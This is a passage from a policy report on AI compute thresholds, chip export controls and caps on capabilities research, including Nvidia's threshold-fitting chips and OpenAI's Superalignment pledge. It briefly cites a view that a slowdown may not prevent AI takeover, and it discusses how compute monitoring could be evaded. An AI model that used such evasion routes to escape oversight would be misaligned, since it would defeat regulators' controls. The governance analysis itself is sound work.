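This is 7.5 × 10^24 if s is 20 per cent, which would put the model below the EU threshold, and 2.5 × 10^25 if s is 76 per cent, which would put it well above. A regulator that made this adjustment would have to defend its choice of s to every developer near the threshold.

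### More compute for each answer

Longer reasoning, or many attempts at the same problem, can improve a finished model's answers without extra training. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, using 100 to 1,000 times more compute than is optimal for each answer usually makes up for a hundredfold reduction in training compute. In mathematics and programming, they estimate that 100,000 to a million times more compute per answer makes up for a 1,000- to 10,000-fold reduction.

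Saving training compute in this way makes each answer more expensive. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, an answer with 100 to 1,000 times the compute costs $1 to $10, and one with a million times the compute costs $10,000. Few people would pay these prices for help with an email, but a criminal group might pay them for a way to break into a bank's computer systems. Dangerous uses may therefore be among the few that are worth the cost of running a modestly trained model with a large inference budget.

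Pistillo and Villalobos recommend counting inference compute. Adding all of it to the training total would work badly, because the total would then depend on the model's popularity. A small model with 10 billion parameters that generated 10^15 tokens would perform about 2 × 10^25 operations and pass the EU threshold from inference alone. A better rule would convert the compute available for one answer into an equivalent amount of training. If the developer offered a setting with 1,000 times the optimal compute, the regulator could multiply a training total of 10^24 operations by 100 and treat the model as if its training had taken 10^26.

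The conversion would differ from task to task, and developers would lose much of their advance certainty. They also can't control how long other people run a downloaded model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and finds that most already have a basis in commercial technology. But none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, and monitoring individual queries intrudes on users' privacy far more than monitoring a training run.

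### Looking for a pile of models below the line

A developer can lower the counted total with any of these techniques without intending to avoid a law. To tell avoidance from coincidence, tax researchers look for clusters just below a threshold, like the cluster of houses with nine windows under the window tax.

Their method is called a bunching test. When businesses must register for a tax once their turnover passes a certain line, researchers can sort them into narrow bands of turnover and use the bands far from the line to predict how many businesses should be in the bands next to it. If they expect 1,000 businesses just below the line and 980 just above, but find 1,400 and 620, about 400 businesses have probably either limited their sales or reported only some of them. The test works best when a tax authority has exact figures for thousands of businesses.

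There are far too few AI models to test whether developers keep training compute just below a threshold. On the incomplete count that CSIS reported for May 2026, about fifteen models were between 10^25 and 10^26. If models were equally common just below the EU threshold, the band from 8 × 10^24 to 10^25 would hold about one and a half. If models arrived independently, chance alone would put at least four in that band 6 or 7 per cent of the time, so finding four would be only weak evidence that developers were staying below the line. The test is weaker at the American threshold, where the same count has only three models above the line.

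The estimates are also too rough for such a narrow band. If outsiders can be wrong by a factor of two, they might place a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations anywhere from 4.5 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^25. Errors of that size would make a real cluster of models just below the threshold appear spread across both sides of it. Erben and colleagues note that DeepSeek was the only company with reasoning models that had shared detailed information about its training methods or use of compute.

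The Commission could do better than outsiders, because it can ask providers of general-purpose models for their technical documentation even when the models are below 10^25, though providers of openly licensed models in that range are exempt. The 30 per cent margin would also make the official figures less precise. And if models did cluster just below the line, their developers might have chosen favourable accounting methods, as Elm might, rather than trained less.

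A lack of models above a threshold also doesn't necessarily mean that developers are avoiding it. Pistillo and Villalobos reported, using Epoch AI's data from the end of 2024, that around 20 models appeared to have passed 10^25 and none was known to have passed 10^26, the threshold in Executive Order 14110. A simpler explanation than avoidance is that developers had not yet done training runs of that size.

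A change in the law would provide a better test. If California lowered its threshold from 10^26 to 5 × 10^25 and models then began to cluster just below the new figure, technical reasons could hardly explain the shift. No government has yet changed a compute threshold, so nobody has been able to run this test.

### Avoidance or thrift?

There is little published evidence that developers deliberately avoid compute thresholds. Pistillo and Villalobos describe potential loopholes, and wrote before the EU's duties applied. The industry submission's warning about safety modifications is a prediction about a rule that the Commission did not adopt in that form. This evidence shows that developers have an incentive and the means to keep models below a threshold, but does not prove that any have done so to escape its duties.

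Developers have a strong financial reason to use less training compute even where no law applies. At $125 million for 10^26 operations, cutting a run from 1.5 × 10^26 to 9 × 10^25 saves $75 million. The smaller run also falls below the American threshold, but a company that could get nearly the same performance from it would probably choose it even without the threshold.

The cost of serving customers gives developers another reason to keep models small. A model with 200 billion parameters needs about 4 × 10^26 operations to generate 10^15 tokens, while one with 100 billion needs half as many. At the same price per operation, the smaller model saves $250 million. Distillation makes a small model better, so a company with enough customers would use it whether or not regulators counted the parent model's compute.

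The wish to save money explains large reductions in training compute better than very small ones. If Elm cut its broad total from 1.05 × 10^25 to 9.9 × 10^24, it would save only about $750,000 in compute. The EU's duties to evaluate the model, mitigate its risks and secure it could plausibly cost more than that. A developer that stopped at 9.9 × 10^24 while its model was still improving would therefore deserve more suspicion than one that stopped at 4 × 10^24. McCandlish's disclosure about the Claude models gives no individual totals, so we can't tell from it which kind of reduction Anthropic made.

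A record of the motive, such as a message changing the original training plan, would have to come from inside the company. Erben and colleagues list whistleblower protection as one way to verify compute, along with monitoring large clusters and comparing different measurements of the same run. If Elm reported 8.5 × 10^24 operations based on its model's size and training data, but its chip records showed 1.05 × 10^25, an inspector would know to ask about the missing 2 × 10^24. The gap might come from an honest mistake about synthetic data, but Elm would still have to count those operations.

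## How chip makers and buyers responded to numerical export limits

The evidence that companies deliberately stay within numerical limits is much better for AI chips than for training runs, where nobody has yet shown that a developer did so to avoid a legal threshold. Since 2022 the American government has used numerical limits to decide which chips companies may sell to China without a licence. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has made at least four products that fit those limits, namely the A800, H800, H20 and RTX 4090D. Their specifications are public, so anyone can compare each chip with the rule in force when it appeared.

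### The two figures of October 2022

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the controls. According to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the controls were meant to restrict China's access to computing for nuclear weapons design, military intelligence and surveillance. From 21 October 2022, exporters needed a licence to send the most powerful chips to China, and officials would normally refuse one.

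A chip needed a licence only if it reached two thresholds. The first was a processing score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip can usually do twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones, so both usually give the same score. Nvidia's A100, for example, performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second or 312 trillion 16-bit ones, and scores 4,992 either way.

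The second figure was the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives the limit as 600 gigabytes a second over all inputs and outputs, excluding the connection to memory. A large training run spreads a model over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow links leave the chips idle. The rule covered only chips that reached both figures, so it spared gaming cards, which can compute quickly but don't have fast links to other chips.

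The government based the limits on an existing chip, Nvidia's A100. Nvidia disclosed in a filing that officials wrote to it on 26 August 2022 to require a licence for the A100, the newer H100, and any future chip that matched the A100 on both measures.

By the end of October, Nvidia was producing the A800, an A100 with the same processing score but with the link between chips slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. The company said openly that the chip met the government's test. The H800, which followed in early 2023, was an H100 with its link slowed from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second. Its processing score of 15,832 was more than three times the limit, but it needed no licence because it stayed under the limit on link speed.

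The slower link was a fairly small handicap. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in less than two months, setting aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage traffic between chips. The main run took 3.3 × 10^24 operations and, according to DeepSeek, 2.66 million chip-hours. That works out to about 3.4 × 10^14 operations a second for each chip, compared with about 4 × 10^14 for an H100 in a large run. The comparison somewhat favors the H800, because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format that these chips process faster.

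### A new measure and two more chips

In October 2023 the government dropped the link speed from the test. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains that performance density took its place. This is

performance density = processing score / chip area in square millimetres

Without a limit on density, a company could divide a powerful chip into several small ones, each with a low score, and sell them to be reconnected. The 1990s limits on whole computers failed partly for that reason. A low-density chip has to be large for the work it does, so building a big cluster from such chips is expensive.

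For chips made for data centres, the new rule had three levels.

| Processing score and density | Requirement for sales to China |
|---|---|
| Score of 4,800 or more; or score of at least 1,600 with density of at least 5.92 | Licence, normally refused |
| Score from 2,400 to 4,800 with density from 1.6 to 5.92; or score of at least 1,600 with density from 3.2 to 5.92 | Notify the government first; it may then require a licence |
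| Lower than these | Normally none |

A chip was exempt if it scored below 4,800 and was neither designed nor marketed for data centres. The next table shows how both rules apply to Nvidia's chips, with densities calculated from their published sizes.

| Chip | Processing score | Link between chips (GB/s) | Density | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Licence | Licence |
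| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | None | Licence |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | None | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | (Not yet made) | None |
| RTX 4090 (gaming) | 5,285 | No special link | 8.7 | None | Notification or licence |
| RTX 4090D (gaming) | 4,707 | No special link | 7.7 | (Not yet made) | None |

The H20 fits the second rule as closely as the A800 fitted the first. Its score is 32 points below 2,400, and its density is a little below 3.2. Nvidia used a chip as large as the H100 but left most of its arithmetic capacity switched off, which lowered both the score and the density. Nvidia could also restore the link speed to 900 gigabytes a second, because the rule no longer counted link speed.

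Nvidia released the RTX 4090D ten weeks after the new rule. Its score is 11 per cent lower than that of the RTX 4090, but Nvidia said it was only about 5 per cent slower in games.

Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular line to make it useful for AI, she would "control it the very next day". The middle level of the rule served the same purpose by requiring companies to notify officials before shipping chips close to the licence limit. But the H20 was below the middle level too, and it stayed on sale for more than a year.

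The revision reduced what Chinese buyers could get. An H20 has less than a sixth of the H800's processing score, so buyers would need nearly seven H20s to match one H800 in training. Nvidia said its data-centre sales to China fell sharply in the quarter to January 2024. It could afford to lose those sales at the time because other customers were buying all it could make. Nvidia's *Q4FY24 CFO Commentary* reports that total data-centre revenue rose 27 per cent in the same quarter.

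### Memory, which neither rule counted

The H20 was much better at running models than at training them. To generate a token for a single user, a chip has to read all of the model's active parameters from memory, and this usually takes longer than the arithmetic. The H20 reads about 4,000 gigabytes a second and the H100 about 3,350. If a model's active parameters take up 70 gigabytes, the H20 can generate at most 57 tokens a second for one user, and the H100 at most 48. The H100 is faster when serving many users at once, because it can then do arithmetic for all of them each time it reads the parameters.

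In April 2025 the government closed this gap with a letter to Nvidia. According to Nvidia's filing, the company now needed an export licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the letter arrived, and it wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use. In August the government began granting licences for the H20.

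### Quotas for countries

All of these limits applied to the power of a single chip, so a buyer could order as many permitted chips as it liked. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, his administration added limits on quantity. The new rule is usually called the diffusion rule, after the title of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). It let 18 allies, including Japan and Germany, buy chips with few limits, kept the near-ban on China, and set quotas for most other countries.

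Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) puts the allocation for 2025 to 2027 at a total processing score of 790 million per country. Each H100 scores 15,832, so the allocation covers about 50,000 of them. A government that promised to protect the chips to American standards could get up to twice as many. Officials would set later allocations after a yearly review.

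Export Compliance Daily describes an exception for small orders of up to 26.9 million in total processing performance, or about 1,700 H100s, which the Bureau considered too few to threaten national security. The limit applied to each buyer each year, and these orders did not count towards the country's allocation. Thirty unrelated companies in one country could have bought 51,000 H100s in a year without using any of that allocation. A government or company that wanted a large cluster would have had an obvious reason to split its orders among many buyers.

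The rule also set quotas as shares of a company's computing power. An approved American cloud company could build data centres abroad without using up the country allocations, but it had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside the group of allies. As with a cap on research compute expressed as a share, a company could raise its limit by growing elsewhere. A company with a million H100-equivalents could have put 70,000 of them in Malaysia, and one with two million could have put 140,000 there.

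None of these quotas limited a sale, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would withdraw the rule. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) lists the stated reasons: the rule stifled innovation, was too complex and damaged diplomatic relations. At first the government only stopped enforcing the rule, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains. The government formally repealed it in November 2026. The response to the quotas was political, as chip companies and foreign governments protested before anyone had to find a way around the numbers.

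### Half of American sales

In January 2026, the United States relaxed its controls on chip exports to China but limited the quantity that could be sold. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider applications to sell certain chips to China case by case instead of normally refusing them. A chip qualifies if its processing score is below 21,000 and its memory speed is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 has a processing score of 15,832, and AMD's MI325X scores 20,919, which is 0.4 per cent under the processing limit.

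This time the government tried to prevent companies from designing chips to fit just within the limit. The relaxation covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, so a new chip with a score of 20,900 would not qualify. The exporter must explain any change in a chip's specifications since its launch. An independent American laboratory must test every shipment, though it may choose a sample instead of testing every chip.

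The volume condition limits a product's exports to China, measured by total processing score, to half of what has been shipped to American customers for use in the United States. If Americans have bought 800,000 H200s, the limit for China is 400,000. The Bureau wanted to prevent China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's and Chinese orders from delaying American orders.

The rule limiting a product's sales to China to half its American sales is looser than it sounds. It counts American sales since the product's launch, so companies could support their first applications with years of past sales. Each product also has its own limit, so if Nvidia and AMD both sold the maximum, Chinese buyers could have 400,000 H200s plus half of AMD's American total. But a product's limit will stop growing once American customers stop buying it, and officials can refuse an application that meets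 every condition.

The rule left the near-ban in place for Chinese companies' data centres outside China. ChinaTalk reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own sites in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that the Bureau returned the applications without acting on them. Chinese companies could still use chips abroad that they did not own.

### Rented compute

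As controls on sales to China tightened, demand for AI chips rose in nearby countries, where companies built data centres and rented out computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers. ChinaTalk estimates that chips rented abroad make up about a fifth of China's AI compute and a third of what it can use to train its most advanced models, the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s. It describes these figures as illustrative.

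An interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre outside the United States if the supplier knows that the data centre gives Chinese companies access to a total processing score above 12 million. (The rule treats companies from Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes in the same way.) Dividing by 15,832 gives

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

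A cluster of that size can run models for many customers, but it trains large ones slowly. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, it would take about four months to train a model like DeepSeek V3 and more than ten years to train one that requires 10^26 operations.

Because the limit is measured in processing score, it allows fewer chips as each chip's score rises. National Law Review calculates that it takes 334 of Nvidia's B200s to exceed the limit, but only 223 of the later B300s. The B300 scores higher mainly because it is faster at 4-bit arithmetic. It is no faster than the B200 at 8-bit, so a company training in 8 bits gets about a third less useful compute from the permitted number of B300s than from the permitted number of B200s.

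An operator might split its Chinese customers between sites that each stay below 12 million. The rule counters this by adding together data centres that share work over a network. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators with several sites to check whether the government would count them as one, and to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Splitting would also be impractical on the present scale, because 1.2 million H100s would have to be spread across nearly 1,600 unconnected data centres of 757 each.

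The limit does not cover data centres in the United States, so a Chinese company could get around it more easily by renting chips in Virginia, though ChinaTalk expects the government to deal with this. Those chips might also count as American sales under the H200 condition, which would raise the number that could go to China.

Another exclusion covers compute used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products people see. An operator must file with the Bureau to use this exclusion, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). One operator, DayOne, runs the two largest sites in the Malaysian state of Johor and earns 69 per cent of its revenue from a company with a short-video platform, probably ByteDance, according to ChinaTalk. If officials accepted that most of that company's computing was for recommendations,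 much of the compute it rents would remain available.

Oracle cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November, before the Bureau issued the rule, because American officials had expressed concern. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence. ChinaTalk estimates that blocking each additional 10% of China's rented compute would delay the growth of the country's frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028, but it doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule firmly.

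### Redesign, renting and smuggling

Nvidia was gaming the export limits with the A800, H800, H20 and RTX 4090D, but it could legally sell each chip to ordinary Chinese customers as long as the chip stayed outside those limits.

The legality of renting is less clear. The Bureau once advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes this advice and calls the new rule a significant change of policy. The Bureau now maintains that some of these arrangements have been illegal since 2023, because the chips were exported "for" Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster thinks these claims can be contested. Supplying chips to a Chinese company's own data centre abroad, however, has required a licence since November 2023, according to Greenberg Traurig's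 *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026).

Smuggling means sending controlled chips to China without the required licence, usually with false papers. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty to a scheme involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. A larger case is unresolved. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that American, Singaporean and Malaysian authorities are investigating possible diversion, and that the American inquiry concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents out computing power. None of the three countries' authorities has announced a finding against Megaspeed.

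A better-chosen limit would not stop smuggling, because smugglers ignore any limit. The November rule therefore requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers whose suppliers report the sales monthly.

### What carries over to training compute

Export officials changed their limits far more often than any legislature has changed an AI threshold, largely because the law lets them act without first seeking public comment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) also gives a reason for acting quickly, arguing that a six-month delay before the first rule would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment. Advance notice of a lower compute threshold could similarly give AI developers time to act before it took effect.

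The US government's ability to change export limits quickly didn't prevent gaming or keep policy consistent. Nvidia took about two months to produce the A800, and the government took another year to control it. In April 2025, officials stopped sales of the H20, which had a score of 2,368. Nine months later, they invited applications to export chips with scores up to 21,000.

The most useful revisions changed what the rules measured. Lowering the 2022 processing limit from 4,800 to 4,000 would not have restricted the A800 or H800, which were legal because of their slower links. Similarly, lowering a training threshold would not cover compute that the law doesn't count.

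Nvidia also had much stronger reasons to design its products around a numerical limit than most AI developers have today. A chip just under the limit let it keep selling in a market worth billions of dollars a quarter, and it could still sell the full version everywhere else. A developer that stays below 10^26 operations in California avoids some reports and perhaps a safety framework, but it normally has to offer the smaller model to all its customers. The history of the A800 and H20 is therefore a better guide to how companies would behave under a prohibition, or under much heavier duties, than to how they would behave under current rules like California's.

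Officials could also see what Nvidia was doing. A chip maker sells thousands of identical chips and has to tell buyers what they can do, so a regulator can buy one and test it. When the H20 appeared with a score of 2,368, the reason for that figure was obvious. Training runs are harder to check. Each happens once, inside a company that usually keeps the number of operations secret, and a regulator can't work out that number from the finished model. Finding out whether a developer had cut a run short to stay below a threshold would require the company's records, and by then the model might have been on sale for months.

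## Can compute change use while the reported share stays the same?

A company could report that 20 per cent of its compute went to capabilities R&D in each of two years, yet do far more of that research in the second year. This could happen either because the company has more chips or because it now reports some of the research under another category.

### A fifth of a growing fleet

If we count the computing power of Dean and Larsen's example company as 100 units, 66 go to capabilities work when there is no cap. Of these, 64 go to R&D and 2 to customer traffic that the company later trains on. A 20 per cent cap cuts capabilities work to 20 units, 19 for R&D and 1 for customer traffic.

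The company then buys more chips. *Globalni kapacitet AI-ja udvostručuje se svakih sedam mjeseci*, an article in the Croatian IT magazine Mreža, reports that the world's total AI chip capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. (The estimate relies on revenue figures and analysts' reports, and includes chip designers other than Nvidia and Google only from 2024.) If the company's fleet grows at that rate, it has 330 units after a year, and 20 per cent of that is 66. The company is then back to the amount it used before the cap, without ever having reported more than 20 per cent.

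| Units of compute | When the cap begins | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet | 100 | 330 | 1,089 |
| Capabilities work with no cap (66 per cent) | 66 | 218 | 719 |
| Capabilities work under a cap of 20 per cent | 20 | 66 | 218 |
| Capabilities work under a cap of 20 units | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The share cap still does something, because without it the company would have 218 units on capabilities work after a year instead of 66. But it only puts the company a fixed distance behind where it would have been. If the uncapped share is p, the cap is s and the fleet grows by a factor of g each year, the company regains its old amount of capabilities compute after

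t = ln(p/s) / ln(g) years

If the capped use starts at 66 per cent of the company's compute and the fleet grows 3.3-fold each year, a 20 per cent cap keeps that use below its old absolute level for one year, a 15 per cent cap for about 15 months and a 5 per cent cap for a little over two years. If the fleet only doubles each year, the 20 per cent cap keeps it below that level for about 21 months.

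Dean and Larsen give a similar figure, but for the delay to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap starting in January 2027 would postpone it by a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use the time to put a more durable policy in place.

Under the share cap, a company must add five units of hardware for each extra unit of capabilities compute and use the other four for something else. That is expensive unless customers will pay for those four. Chips are also hard to get. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports that the price of renting H100s on a one-year contract rose 60 per cent in a year, and quotes an AI company's co-founder on data centres that developers announced and then cancelled. The 3.3-fold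 growth is therefore an assumption, and some companies will fall well short of it. But a company with enough paying customers would expand anyway, and its research could then expand too without exceeding the share cap.

A cap on the amount of compute, such as the one that *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends, doesn't have this weakness. As the fleet grows, twenty units fall to 6 per cent of it after one year and less than 2 per cent after two.

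An absolute cap depends more than a cap on share does on how the regulator converts different chips into one unit. Suppose a fleet has 50 H100s and 20 newer chips, each of which counts as 2.5 H100s. The total is 100 units, and a company that uses 8 of the newer chips for capabilities research reports 20 units, or 20 per cent. If each newer chip is actually worth 4 H100s for that research, the company is using 32 units out of 130. It has exceeded a 20-unit cap by 60 per cent, but its share is only about 25 per cent, because the same mistake understated the total.

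### What better algorithms add

These figures count only hardware. If developers need a third as much compute each year as the year before for the same result, as estimated, 20 units would match 60 of today's after one year and 180 after two. Under the share cap, the fleet also grows, so the company's 66 units would match 198 of today's after one year, and its 218 units would match about 1,960 after two.

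Even a cap on the absolute amount therefore weakens over time. With threefold gains each year, after about 13 months the company's 20 units would match its original 66. To hold its research to the equivalent of 20 of today's units, the regulator would have to cut the absolute cap to 6.7 units after a year, or the share cap to about 2 per cent.

The threefold rate probably overstates what would happen under a tight cap. Companies find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which the cap would restrict, although they could still read about other people's improvements or think of ones that need little testing. Companies could keep producing better models every year with the same twenty units of research compute, so either kind of cap slows progress without setting a maximum capability level. The AI Futures Project would have the government measure the companies' models, including unreleased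 ones, and adjust the required shares if capabilities rose too fast.

### Which machines belong in the total

A share also depends on what the company divides by. In Dean and Larsen's example, 7 of the 100 units are idle, so 20 units are 20 per cent of the whole fleet but 21.5 per cent of the working units.

The difference is larger while a company is expanding. Suppose new racks with 50 units arrive and stand unused for two months. If they count towards the total, the fleet is 150 units and the cap allows 30 for capabilities research. Those 30 would be 32 per cent of the 93 units that are switched on. A cap on the share of compute in use would avoid this.

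Counting idle chips in the total can make minimum shares impossible to meet. The AI Futures Project's minimums for customers and safety research add up to 95 per cent, so a company with 7 per cent of its chips idle could not meet both.

AI companies rent much of their compute and sometimes work together to get it. Hindustan Times reports that even companies run by Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, who are bitter rivals, have done so. A rule has to specify whether rented chips count for the company that owns them or the one that uses them, and how to treat research that a partner carries out.

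Suppose a company reports using 20 of its 100 units of compute for capabilities research, while a partner uses all 40 of its units for capabilities research and shares the results. Together they use 60 of their 140 units, or 43 per cent, to improve the company's models. The company's reported share of 20 per cent is accurate, and an affiliate rule like California's wouldn't change it if neither company controlled the other.

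Dean and Larsen single out outside compute as an area where a disclosure could mislead without explicit deception. They want each company to state in its report that it is not relying on outside compute. This seems a sensible minimum, because a company that hid such use would then be making a false statement rather than just omitting a fact, and a regulator could punish it for that.

Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost any restriction on AI research fails if a company can do the forbidden work on computers that nobody effectively monitors. This includes restrictions that are not written in terms of compute, such as a required delay before a company uses a new model internally.

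### Work with two purposes

Even if everyone agrees on the total compute, somebody still has to decide which work counts as capabilities research, and the AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities. For example, safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback to make AI do what people want, but it also turned awkward text predictors into chatbots that millions of people use.

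How mixed work is counted can change a company's figure a good deal. Suppose that, of 100 units of compute, 12 go to research that improves only capabilities and 8 to research that improves both capabilities and safety. The company reports 20 per cent under Dean and Larsen's definition, which counts anything that makes AI more capable. Under a definition that counted only pure capabilities work, it would report 12 per cent, and could move another 8 units into that work and still report 20 per cent.

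According to *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026), a definition is workable only if limiting the activities it covers would slow AI progress substantially, even if companies adjust or relabel their work to stay outside it. Reasonable experts should also mostly agree on how the definition classifies a given activity, although they may disagree about how much that activity helps capabilities.

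The simplest definition that does all this counts all of an AI company's work as capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield reject it because they want companies to be able to spend the remaining compute on safety, and because outside access to models spreads power and lets more people learn what AI can do. But they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI development. They suggest removing the exemption for narrow safety work, narrow product development or both if the boundary proves too hard to apply.

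This is the right way to err if the aim is to slow capabilities, but it also hinders some safety research. A team whose method improves both safety and capabilities has to compete for the same 20 units as a team that works only on capabilities, and the company may well choose the second team.

The AI Futures Project considers an alternative to making companies publish their safety research. Companies could keep the research private, and auditors would estimate how much each company would gain by using the results in its best models. The required safety share would then change with that gain.

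Some capability gain from safety research is likely either way. In its modelling, the AI Futures Project assumes that the 25 per cent of compute reserved for safety advances capabilities as much as another 5 per cent of declared capabilities research would. A company that declares a 5 per cent share would therefore improve its models as if the share were 10 per cent. The same 5 points would matter much less under a 20 per cent cap, where they would raise the effective share to 25 per cent.

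### Customers' requests and internal use

Compute used to serve customers may also produce training data. Customer service looks like the easiest category to recognise, since an outsider sends a request and usually pays for the answer. However, a company might answer a programmer's question in March, report the compute as customer service, and put a paraphrase of the conversation into a training set in June. The March report would be correct when published but need revising in June.

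The cap makes this category more important. In Dean and Larsen's example, the company trains on about a tenth of its customer traffic before the cap, or 2 units out of 21. With the cap, customer traffic grows to 52 units. If the company still trained on a tenth of it, about 5 units would count towards the limit of 20, leaving 15 for ordinary R&D. The example company avoids this by training on only 1 unit of customer traffic.

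Auditors can't read all of this traffic, because some customers have zero-data-retention agreements, under which the company does not keep the text of their requests. For those customers, Dean and Larsen's log would contain no conversations for an auditor to check.

A company's own use of its models is harder to sort. It includes safety tests, AI agents that write code, and the practice attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning. A coding agent might repair the billing system and then improve the training software, using the same model and chips for both. Dean and Larsen's log would help with research jobs that an agent launches directly, but it would help less when a researcher follows an agent's advice a week later.

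Hardware measurements can't settle these questions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes software that uses signs such as power use and network traffic to recognise AI training, with 95 per cent accuracy in data centres whose operators cooperate. Nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to evade it. It also recognises only the type of computation, and training a model to detect misuse can look much the same from outside as training a more capable chatbot.

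The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes the amount and allocation of compute among the things that inspectors could verify now or in the near future. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that checking only the split between training models and running them would not be enough to prevent covert development. Both can be right, because an inspector may be able to establish that 60 per cent of a company's compute ran finished models without knowing what those models were doing.

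### OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. It publicly promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over the next four years.

The phrase "to date" fixes the base at what OpenAI had secured in July 2023. If that was 100 units and its compute then grew 3.3-fold a year, the pledged 20 units would be only 6 per cent of the total by July 2024 and less than 2 per cent by July 2025. A reader who took the pledge to mean 20 per cent of whatever OpenAI had at the time would have expected 218 units in 2025, about eleven times as many. As a company grows, a fixed base makes a cap on capabilities research stricter but weakens a promise of compute for safety research.

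The wording left other questions open. "Secured" might include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not received. The four years could mean that the team would have 20 units for alignment throughout, or that it would get one year's use of 20 units spread over the whole period, which is 5 units at a time.

In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to 20 per cent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

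That summer, five US senators asked whether OpenAI would honour the commitment. The company replied that the commitment had always covered safety work across OpenAI, not just one team. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also wrote publicly that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety efforts.

OpenAI's reading has some merit, since the company wrote in the original announcement that it expected many teams to contribute. But it promised the compute for aligning superintelligence, and described the new team's work as additional to its existing efforts to make models like ChatGPT safer. If those efforts also count, OpenAI could come closer to 20 per cent without giving alignment researchers any more compute. OpenAI published no breakdown with its reply, so outsiders could not tell whether it had met the pledge on either reading.

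A shortage of chips makes it hard to keep promises of a fixed share of compute. Hindustan Times reports that Google, after paying $2.7 billion to bring back the AI researcher Noam Shazeer, later cut the compute allocated to one of his teams in favour of another project. A safety team promised a percentage of compute in a blog post is unlikely to be better protected when a product needs the same chips.

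### How much error an audit would leave

An audited report would have shown how much compute OpenAI's alignment researchers received, provided the company had defined the base and which work counted. Checking compliance with a binding cap would be harder. Dean and Larsen argue that their basic accounting is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because the slowdown would create strong pressure to skew the figures. A company that has to give up 46 of its 66 units of capabilities compute has much more reason to classify borderline projects in its own favour than one that only has to publish a number.

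Their random sample of 30 projects from the non-capabilities category would catch large errors fairly reliably. If a tenth of the R&D compute in that category went to capabilities work, the chance of the sample missing all of it would be 0.9^30, or about 4 per cent. If only 2 per cent were misfiled, the sample would miss it more than half the time. The method also works only if the project descriptions are accurate and the people reading them can recognise capabilities research.

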